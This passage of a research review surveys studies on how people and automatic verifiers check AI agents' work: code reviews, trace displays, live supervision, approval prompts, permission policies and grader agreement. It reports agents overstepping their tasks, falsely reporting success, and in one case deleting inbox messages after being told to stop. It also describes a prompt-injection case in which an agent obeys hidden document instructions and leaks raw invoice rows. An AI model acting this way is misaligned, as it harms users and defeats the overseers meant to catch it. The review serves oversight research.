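The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks from the first extra check to the final fix. The tasks ended as follows:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the displayed checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
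| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Resolved it in another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced output that would have exposed the defect. When participants did produce such output, they recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases. A clearer display of test results could therefore have prevented about five of the failures. The researchers suggest that future tools point out untested requirements, which would address many more failures, but they did not try this.

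Participants resolved 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but the checks exposed the defect more often and participants were better at recognising it. Between rounds they had seen how their first three solutions turned out, and one participant said that an unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what kind of experiment it was.

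Skill in Python also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate work to agents had apparently not learned to check it better.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program. Participants judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit.

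### Checking after a visible failure

An obvious failure might make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

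Fading alertness alone does not explain these numbers well. Participants resolved 14 of the 36 silent defects (39%) that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure made people alert and one correct task returned them to normal, they should have resolved about 39% of the silent defects that followed the correct task, but they resolved 9%. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so half of those 36 tasks came after a visible failure in the previous round. The experiment gives some reason to think that a failure prompts a closer look at the next task, but it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

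### When there is too much text to read

The functions in these experiments were short, but real sessions produce far more text. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched how four software engineers handled that text while using Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that found a particular Excel workbook and copied data from it. All four worked hard at the planning stage, and three read the agent's plan closely. Two looked around the room while the agent wrote and ran the code. When the results arrived, one of the four said, "I'm not reading all of that".

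Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. They had judged the work mainly by the Excel file, and one engineer who found inconsistencies in it had the agent correct them.

Catalan and colleagues treat this as a worrying loss of engagement. For a single job, though, it was a fairly sensible way to check, since the user wanted the file and the number of functions was irrelevant to it. The risk is greater if someone reuses the script on other workbooks, because one good file doesn't show how the code handles different data. The study had four participants, one task and no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes people miss when they check this way.

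*Atlas* (2026), a study of tools for reviewing research agents, includes interviews with 12 researchers. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. The number was in the code, where a search would have found it immediately.

### The same work as text and as a diagram

Several experiments have shown people the same agent's work in different forms. *WaitGPT* (2024) is the most useful here because its participants had to judge whether the work was correct. Twelve people examined data analyses written by a language model. For some analyses they saw the code with comments, and for others they saw a diagram of the code's steps and could ask to see the code. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

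| Analysis | Judged correctly from code | Judged correctly with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values that were stored as text | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Combined values by the wrong rule | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left out a necessary step (four tasks) | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Correct (four tasks) | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The diagram may have helped with the sorting error, which was in a step it showed. It made no difference to the omissions. In one of those tasks, the model was asked to find the ten best-paid current employees but did not exclude people on leave. A missing filter is no easier to see in a diagram than in code. Even so, 10 of the 12 participants said the diagram made them more confident in the results.

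Diagrams have done much better when people had to find something they knew was there. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people questions about ten excerpts from coding sessions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Each person saw five excerpts as ordinary terminal text and five in VibeTrace, which draws the session as a tree. Accuracy rose from 76% with the text to 95% with the tree, and the time per question fell from 100 seconds to 44.

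VibeTrace marks failed steps in red. One user saw three red steps in a long session, found that the first was harmless, and traced the missing final web page to the other two. The billing defect would not have produced a red step, because that program ran without an error even though it printed the wrong total.

The smallest study, *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), reports the largest difference. Five people searched sets of 25 coding sessions for particular features, such as a command that the agent had repeated at least 20 times. They completed 2 of 25 searches with a command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with a graph. They always used the command-line viewer first, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search. A short program could also have counted repeated commands in the raw text, but searching text this way requires a suitable tool and a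 definite question. The 3,973 sessions that Jyu and colleagues released average 35,664 lines each, so few people would read such logs from end to end.

The benefit of a new layout also depends on the question the reviewer is trying to answer. Both displays in the *AgentGUI* experiment offered the same categories of information. Zhao and colleagues found statistically significant time savings for questions about how long stages took and which files the agent had produced, but not for questions about terminal actions or debugging.

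In *Atlas*, 14 researchers reviewed long research runs in a chat-style log and in a workspace that included a tree of the agent's decisions. The log contained the same abandoned directions as the tree, but people often failed to find them there. All 14 preferred the tree for understanding what the agent had decided and why. These were opinions, and the study didn't count the errors people caught. But in a later trial, one participant concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then learned from the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset. *Atlas* also warns that a new view can itself be hard to understand. One participant didn't know on what basis the software had grouped papers into clusters.

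These studies don't settle whether text is easier to review than images, because their diagrams are still largely made of words and most of the work was code or research. No published experiment appears to have shown people the same computer-use run as screenshots and as text and measured how many errors they caught in each. Experimenters would have to choose the errors carefully, because using mostly errors that are easier to spot in one format would decide the result in advance. For example, a wrong amount may be easy to find in a log but lie outside every screenshot, while a click on the wrong product photo may be obvious in a screenshot but appear in the log only as two coordinates.

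### From code to screens

For someone reviewing on-screen work, a green "Submitted" banner is much like a set of passing checks. It appears whether or not the agent chose the right account code, so looking at it again is a generic check. A relevant check would be to open the claim and read the account code. As with the refund, the reviewer has to think of what specifically could be wrong before any display can help.

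A programmer can test a function on as many invented inputs as they like, but an agent's action in a live account has already happened, and a reviewer shouldn't send a second payment just to find out how the agent handled the first. However, the reviewer of a single payment needs to check only that payment, while the reviewer of a function has to think of cases that may come up later.

The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for screen work. Detection could be lower there, because a trace of screen work may not record the error, whereas the code in the experiment always contained the defect. It could also be higher, because someone who files expenses every month may know the expense portal better than an intermediate programmer knows Python.

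Many runs will need both kinds of checking. Suppose an agent writes a script that copies 300 invoices from a spreadsheet into an accounting program, and the script ignores refunds. The terminal shows that 300 rows were processed, and a screenshot of the accounting program shows the first 20, none of them a refund. A reviewer can find the error without reading any code by looking up one of the spreadsheet's refunds in the accounting program, but only if they think to check a refund.

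## Experiments on watching and approving an agent while it works

Someone who watches an agent work, or approves its steps, can stop a mistake before it takes effect. They may also see a notice that appears and vanishes between two stored screenshots. But a live view shows only the part of the screen the agent is using, at the agent's pace. People have to recognise a problem and act on it in time, and the experiments suggest that recognising it is harder.

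### Four strategies on live websites

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the task between person and agent and how closely they involved the person during the run. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the rest.

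A made-up example shows why the two effects need separate measurements. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 runs and its supervisor stops half of them, so 20 runs end badly. If agreeing on a plan first halves the number of problematic actions, and the supervisor still stops half, only 10 runs end badly. This is much safer, but the supervisor is no better at recognising a problem, so the gulf of evaluation is as wide as before. However, if plans mainly prevent the obvious problems, the remaining ones are harder to recognise, and an unchanged success rate may hide some improvement in the supervisor's ability to spot them.

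No strategy got the best participant ratings on every measure. Chen and colleagues explain when people intervened by pointing to the controls they had and to whether a risky moment became "legible" as one that needed judgement. People who think the agent's next click is routine have little reason to press a pause button.

### Manipulative websites

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of which moments people recognise. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing.

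In the first test, six agents worked without supervision. Agents based on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Agents often avoided a pattern by accident. For example, an agent that picks the first suitable product also ignores a false claim that stocks are running out. Agents that recognised a problem did not always act on it. Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in a shopping cart and checked out anyway.

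Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. The supervised runs were recordings, which spared participants long waits and kept the agent's behaviour the same for everyone. Participants could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting it continue, or reject them by skipping the task. The averages below are calculated from the published rates.

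| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
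| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

The first five rows are the patterns that had made Operator stop and ask. Operator had avoided the manipulation without help on the other 11 sites, so a supervisor who approved everything there would probably have done well. The supervisor's judgement mattered most on the first five patterns, where people avoided the manipulation only slightly more than half the time. They still did better than they did alone, except on the registration page, where several people considered creating an account normal practice.

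Tang and colleagues say that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show a reduction in ten. Of the other six, four had perfect scores in both conditions and two had lower scores under supervision.

A more serious limitation is that all 16 websites were manipulative, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. Participants often ended a task at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They could avoid a manipulation this way without identifying it.

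Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, and they reacted when it did something they would not have done. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices. A box that is already ticked prompts neither response, because the agent causes the harm by leaving the box alone, so the supervisor has no action to see.

### Divided attention

The recordings showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions in another, a layout that several commercial agents also used. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. While looking at one panel, a participant could miss the action or explanation in the other. Some participants stopped watching the actions and followed only the plan.

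They were watching a video they could pause. In a real run, a person who looks away from the page for a few seconds may miss an action that the agent has already completed, unless the software lets them stop the agent or replay the step.

Supervisors also looked at less of each page. Several examined only the product the agent selected and overlooked manipulative claims attached to other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Participants said they had not noticed any manipulation 66% of the time after supervising and 59% after working alone. Supervisors therefore reported noticing manipulation slightly less often, even though they avoided it more often. Their better results probably came from Operator's own behaviour and their readiness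 to stop it rather than from a better understanding of the page.

Tang and colleagues suggest putting the agent's reasons and warnings on the web page itself, so that people have one place to look. They did not test this, and highlighting the agent's choice could make people even less likely to look at the alternatives.

### What a person sees at the moment of consent

Many products ask for the user's attention only at particular steps, through an approval prompt that shows a small part of the trace just before an action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) show how much such a prompt can leave out.

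In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. One of the documents contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule, because the agent copied the raw rows into it several steps earlier.

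Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. This gave 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on harmless ones for each display.

| Display | What it adds | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact action | The details of the call, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
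| Full log | The user's original instructions and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| Combined consequence | The same facts as the log, plus links and a sentence on their joint effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

The improvement in detection came mostly from giving people more facts. The log also more than doubled the time they took per decision, but spending longer on the plain prompt could not have shown them where report.csv came from.

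The last two rows show the same evidence arranged in two ways. For the invoice case, the final display begins its summary with "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and highlights the events that support it. With that display, people approved ten fewer of the 120 unsafe requests and decided slightly faster. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may help, but the study was too small to be sure. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

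People's confidence matched their accuracy a little better with the combined display than with the log. The Magentic-UI checklist, by contrast, made people more confident in wrong answers. One plausible reason is that the checklist marked requirements as met, while the combined display described an effect and left people to compare it with the original instruction.

The display also takes its facts from a separate recorder instead of the agent's account. This matters if an attacker has taken control of the agent, because people are bad at noticing the deception. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants perceived that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Even so, the person depends on the software that finds the relevant events. Every consequence statement in the approval experiment was correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring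 software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software misses a violation, the person might see an accurate description of the action that leaves out the crucial connection.

Unsafe requests are also likely to be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the best display, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe requests and about 140 of the 990 harmless ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews research on warnings that found repeated exposure can reduce attention, so after a few weeks people would probably reject fewer requests of both kinds.

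### When the prompt shows the problem

People also approve unwanted actions when the prompt describes them plainly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

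One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let eight necessary actions through and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
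|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Excess actions blocked, by person or rule | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

All groups saw the same plain descriptions, including the recipient, data or amount involved, so participants only had to compare the action with the task to see the problem. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person may welcome an offer they didn't ask for. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. However, 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants were not risking their own files or money, which may have made them more permissive.

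The results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people decide more carefully. Model screening removed 8 of the 18 prompts, yet people approved slightly more of the excess actions. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

Writing rules helped least, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting prompts. Why they approved more than the other groups is unclear. They saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", and Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended. People may also have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test this.

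### Approving a plan

A person who approves a plan gives consent even earlier, before the agent has seen most of the pages it will use. In *Plover*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that changing layouts and unexpected dialogs can make an agent drift from what the user intended. The approved plan doesn't include these later events. In the invoice case, the plan might be to total the invoices and send the result to the auditor, which is what the user wants. The agent encounters the hidden instructions only when it opens the document that contains them.

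A plan also cannot show a choice that depends on what the agent finds. "Buy the cheapest suitable flight" does not determine which flight the agent will buy if two cost the same and one has a long stopover, even though the plan looks complete. A person who approves it is approving a method of choosing without seeing the options.

A plan is more useful for catching a foreseeable misunderstanding, such as the wrong website or a forgotten requirement, before the agent spends an hour on it. That would fit the lower rate of problematic actions that Chen and colleagues found with plan-based strategies. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists both plan previews and confirmation of individual steps, and recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. The person confirming the step should also see the original request, because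 they may not have set the task. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, the agent asks a person chosen in the settings.

### Morae and people who cannot see the screen

Screenshots and live video provide no usable evidence for some reviewers. Blind people usually work with a screen reader, software that turns the text and controls of a page into speech or braille. It can't do this with a picture of a page, so a blind reviewer may have no way to notice an error that appears in a streamed image.

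Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, began by observing four blind or low-vision people who used a browser agent for a week. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle carry out. The agent reported success on 484 of them, but annotators judged only 189 of those to be correct. In 113 cases the agent had failed. In the other 182, the request left something open and the agent either picked an option or left a default in place without asking. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning that other flavours cost the same. Interviews suggested that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of such cases.

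The agent Morae is designed to pause at these choices. At each step, a language model checks whether the request is incomplete or several options fit it. If so, Morae collects the details a person would need, such as flavours and ratings, then presents the options as controls that work with a screen reader. It also plays different sounds for clicks, typing and completed actions.

In a test on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae paused at the right step in about 70% of the cases that needed one, compared with 59% for Operator. About 40% of each agent's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. Morae's extra questions hurt its performance on the tasks that needed no pause, where it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator.

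Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the basic agent on which Morae is built:

| Average per participant | Basic agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Completion time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Felt aware of results (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Operator ran in a remote browser and sent back images, so participants could not inspect the page with their own screen readers and had to rely on its report of the outcome. One participant said they were often unsure whether their changes had taken effect. Morae, by contrast, worked in the person's own browser. However, the awareness scores are self-ratings, and Peng and colleagues did not measure how often people noticed when an agent falsely reported success.

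A pause of this kind could also help sighted people. The participant in the dark-patterns experiment who did not see the other products had them on the screen or one click away. When a question lists the alternatives, the supervisor does not have to look in the right place to find them.

### How much to watch

None of these experiments showed a run live to some people and as a stored trace to others, so they can't isolate the value of watching live. The clearest argument for live supervision comes from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which argues that review afterwards may not be enough when an agent sends emails, makes payments or changes live databases, because the damage may be irreversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a person provides no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the important change. Even a person who is present can fail to stop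 an agent in time. Yan recounts how an agent instructed to confirm before acting began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

One argument against constant watching is that attention lapses during long, uneventful monitoring, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues add that to approve a step properly, a person must remember the plan and earlier actions, judge the step as an expert would, and foresee its effects. They argue that current interfaces do little to support this. People who see a system's decision before forming their own are also more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring, and a supervisor who watches an agent choose always sees its decision first.

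Watching also takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each action, and people using the combined display in the invoice study needed a median of 33 seconds. At the slower pace, approving a typical *OSWorld 2.0* run call by call would take longer than doing the task by hand. Several designs are therefore now meant for people who are not watching continuously. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) design an agent's messages for people doing other work. *Calm Agent* (2026) is designed for people who check in now and then.

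Most proposals therefore combine delegation with interruptions at important steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests suspending only the work that depends on the action awaiting approval, while the agent continues with the rest. This holds up less work, but a person or a system still has to recognise the important steps. Morae missed about three in ten of the necessary pauses, and a person who has stopped watching because they expect the agent to ask gets no other warning when it misses one.

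Missing the chance to intervene does less harm when the action can be undone. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people used an ordinary conversational agent and one that displayed the state of the task and had checkpoints they could return to. With the checkpoints, they went back to an earlier state 17 times, compared with 4 times without them, and felt more able to recover from problems. A checkpoint could have restored the deleted timesheet in Yan's simulated day, but could not have recalled the invoice rows once the auditor had received them.

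## How far graders and automatic verifiers agree about agents' runs

The reviewers in the experiments so far had seconds or minutes to make each judgement. People who label runs for a benchmark have more time, written criteria and often some training, so their results show roughly how well a careful reviewer can do with a trace. Researchers also use these labels to test verifiers, automatic systems that judge whether an agent's run succeeded.

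### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who fail most runs will agree on many of them even if neither looks at the trace. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a run. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) compares a verifier with human graders on 100 runs:

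| | Verifier: success | Verifier: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Human: failure | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

They agreed on 94 of the 100 runs, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.94. By chance, both would pass a run 6.67% of the time (0.29 × 0.23) and both would fail it 54.67% of the time (0.71 × 0.77), so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.6134. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.6134) ÷ (1 − 0.6134), or 0.84. By a common convention, values above 0.8 count as almost perfect agreement and values between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate.

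Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of long tasks across several applications, two graders agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs and 98.6% of another's, yet kappa was lower for the second agent (0.86) than for the first (0.88). These figures imply chance agreement of about 81% for the first agent and 90% for the second, so the second agent's runs must have received more uniform verdicts. If every verdict is the same, the formula divides by zero and kappa is undefined.

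### Outcome and process

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators grade runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B. After practising on ten runs with known answers, the annotators judged whether a reasonable user would consider each task done (outcome) and whether the agent had worked well within the limits of its control (process). An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall fails on outcome but can still get full marks for process.

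Two people graded each of 103 tasks without seeing any automatic verdict:

| Judgement | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, as yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, as a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

So two trained people with a written list of criteria disagreed about whether the task was done in 21 of the 103 cases.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on process to its subjectivity, since the grader has to decide whether the agent's steps were reasonable as well as what they achieved. The guidelines penalise an agent for giving up after one failed attempt but not for stopping because a restaurant has no free tables, so a grader who sees an agent stop early has to decide which happened. Some of the disagreement in the last row also comes from the cut-off. The two graders' scores differed by 0.21 on average, and scores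 as close as 0.75 and 0.85 produce opposite verdicts.

People can agree much better about process if they answer narrower questions and have enough time. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each task into about nine subgoals and had annotators label every step of a run. The annotators all had at least six months' experience of such work and spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Kappa was 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aimed at and 0.940 for whether the step completed it. It was lower for whether the step made progress (0.869) and whether the subgoal was possible (0.847). A step that adds a feature but also a bug could reasonably count as progress or not, and a subgoal can seem impossible until someone finds the menu option it needs in a submenu. Few reviewers outside research could spend even five hours on one run.

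In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graders who had video replays of phone agents' runs and could inspect each step agreed on 88.4% of success verdicts. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently graded each of 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. This took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes per run. Most of the 284 runs in OSReward-Hard, a harder subset, were ones on which the graders had disagreed.

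Ordinary users also agree more about results than about how an agent worked. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks, watched replays of two anonymous agents and voted for the better one. Three annotators then re-graded 100 of the runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two graders, was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preference, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety.

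Correctness was the best predictor of the 2,201 votes, but users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to fix its mistakes. They also preferred agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. Users therefore value a good process as well as a correct result, so a vote for an agent is weak evidence that its work was correct. One agent often used code and other tools, and made errors that did not appear on the screen in the replays, so users saw that something had gone wrong but not what.

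### Graders who agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two people can overlook the same thing. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web runs labelled by human experts, who agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-checked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures.

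In one of the eight, the agent had to choose from the items on a page and open the one whose image was a desktop screenshot. It opened a listing for a spring mattress, whose image was a mobile phone screenshot. A grader who checked only that the image was a screenshot would pass the run.

Eight of the 30 success labels were wrong, or 27%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of failed runs that graders pass. One person did the re-check using different guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a different standard rather than an oversight.

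### Test scripts that reject good work

Many benchmarks use a script to check the final state of the machine without human labels. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. They used runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the scripts scored at 55.9% over 361 tasks. They found no mistakes when they examined the runs that the scripts had passed.

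The scripts' failure verdicts were less reliable. Two researchers independently looked for runs that the scripts had wrongly failed. One found 37 and the other 35, with 34 in common. Cui and colleagues report the researchers' agreement as 89.5%, which is the 34 shared cases divided by the 38 that at least one of them found. The published success rate implies that the scripts failed about 159 runs. On that basis, kappa between the two researchers was about 0.93, and roughly one in five of the scripts' failure verdicts were wrong. Correcting the 34 shared cases would raise the agent's score from 56% to about 65%.

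Three examples show how a script can misjudge a run:

- A task asked for Chrome's language to be Korean. The agent changed it with terminal commands instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
- A task asked the agent to rename a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg".
- A task asked for a new column in a table that had columns A and B. The agent used column D, and the script looked only in column C.

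The third case is the most debatable, since many people would expect the new column to be next to the others. In all three cases, the script applied one person's idea of a correct result, written before anyone saw what the agent did. In terms of the detection formula, the script has an excellent record of the state but compares it with too narrow a goal.

Such errors also distort the measured quality of verifiers. Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, agreed with the scripts on 83.1% of runs and with the corrected labels on 92.9%.

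### Reading the application state

A script needs an author who knows the task in advance. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a verifier that works out for itself what to check. It starts after the agent has stopped and proceeds in four stages:

1. It explores the machine or the recording to learn where evidence might be, such as an app's folders and databases.
2. It turns the instruction into a list of requirements, for example that a note exists and contains the right text.
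3. It chooses a check for each unsettled requirement and uses the result to choose the next check.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings into a verdict of success or failure, or into no verdict if the evidence is insufficient.

VeriCUA's rules separate observations of the state from the agent's own claims. The verifier can use a message that the task is complete to decide where to look, but the message alone doesn't prove that the agent met a requirement. On a live machine, one reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but VeriCUA counts it as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. The verifier's tools are read-only so that it doesn't alter the state it is checking.

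If only a recording is available, VeriCUA searches the stored frames, the action log and any saved accessibility trees. It searches forward through the run for support and backward for contradictions, up to three times. If the result is still unclear, it uses a model's initial assessment, based on the last five frames and the log. This happened in 23% of the recordings from WebArena, a set of tasks on test websites.

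| Test set | Accuracy with live machine | Accuracy with recording only |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 79.5% | 86.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 86.4% | not tested |
| WebArena (websites) | not tested | 82.7% |
| OSReward (mixed) | not tested | 87.2% |
| OSReward-Hard | not tested | 70.4% |

The higher figures for recordings in the first two rows do not mean that a recording is better evidence. With a live machine, VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, and the scoring counted each of these as a verdict of failure. With a recording, it guessed instead. When it gave a verdict on a live machine, it was right 95.1% of the time on AndroidWorld, 88.7% on OSWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard. The OSWorld figure is probably too low, because Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes to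 errors in the official script.

A fairer test of what stored data adds comes from AndroidWorld, where VeriCUA judged runs first through the phone's interface alone and then with access to files and databases as well. The published rates fit only these counts for 74 runs:

| VeriCUA's verdict | Interface only | Interface and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Success, correct | 19 | 29 |
| Success, wrong | 3 | 3 |
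| Failure, correct | 10 | 29 |
| Failure, wrong | 1 | 0 |
| No verdict | 41 | 13 |

Using stored data, the verifier settled 28 more runs without passing any more bad ones. According to Sun and colleagues, a file or data stored by an app supported every additional correct verdict.

In one of these runs, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A model that judged the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a checking script written by another model. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and found the extra clips. In another run, the agent had to arrange a playback queue in a given order. Both other methods marked the run as a failure, but the queue was in the right order in the app's playback database, the only available source that could confirm it.

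The model-written script had full access to the phone too, so access to the data was not the only difference. VeriCUA also had two things that the script's author lacked: a record of the phone's storage from before the run, which makes it possible to count new files, and an instruction that "one video" means exactly one.

A recording can be enough to judge a run if it contains the evidence and someone checks the right part of it. In one phone run, the agent chose a park, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one, which two of the three simpler verifiers missed. On WebArena, adding accessibility trees to the screenshots raised the share of runs that VeriCUA could settle from 33% to 75%. Its accuracy stayed at 80.0% because its guesses without the trees had been correct about as often.

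The trace and the stored state also complement each other, as in the auto-renewal example. VAGEN's agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when Cui and colleagues stopped it from examining the live machine, and to 80.5% when they instead stopped it from looking back at earlier screenshots.

### Verifiers as aids to a reviewer

The best evidence that a verifier can help a person comes from the second stage of Rosset and colleagues' study. After judging each run alone, the annotators saw the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, the researchers' own system. They then changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure.

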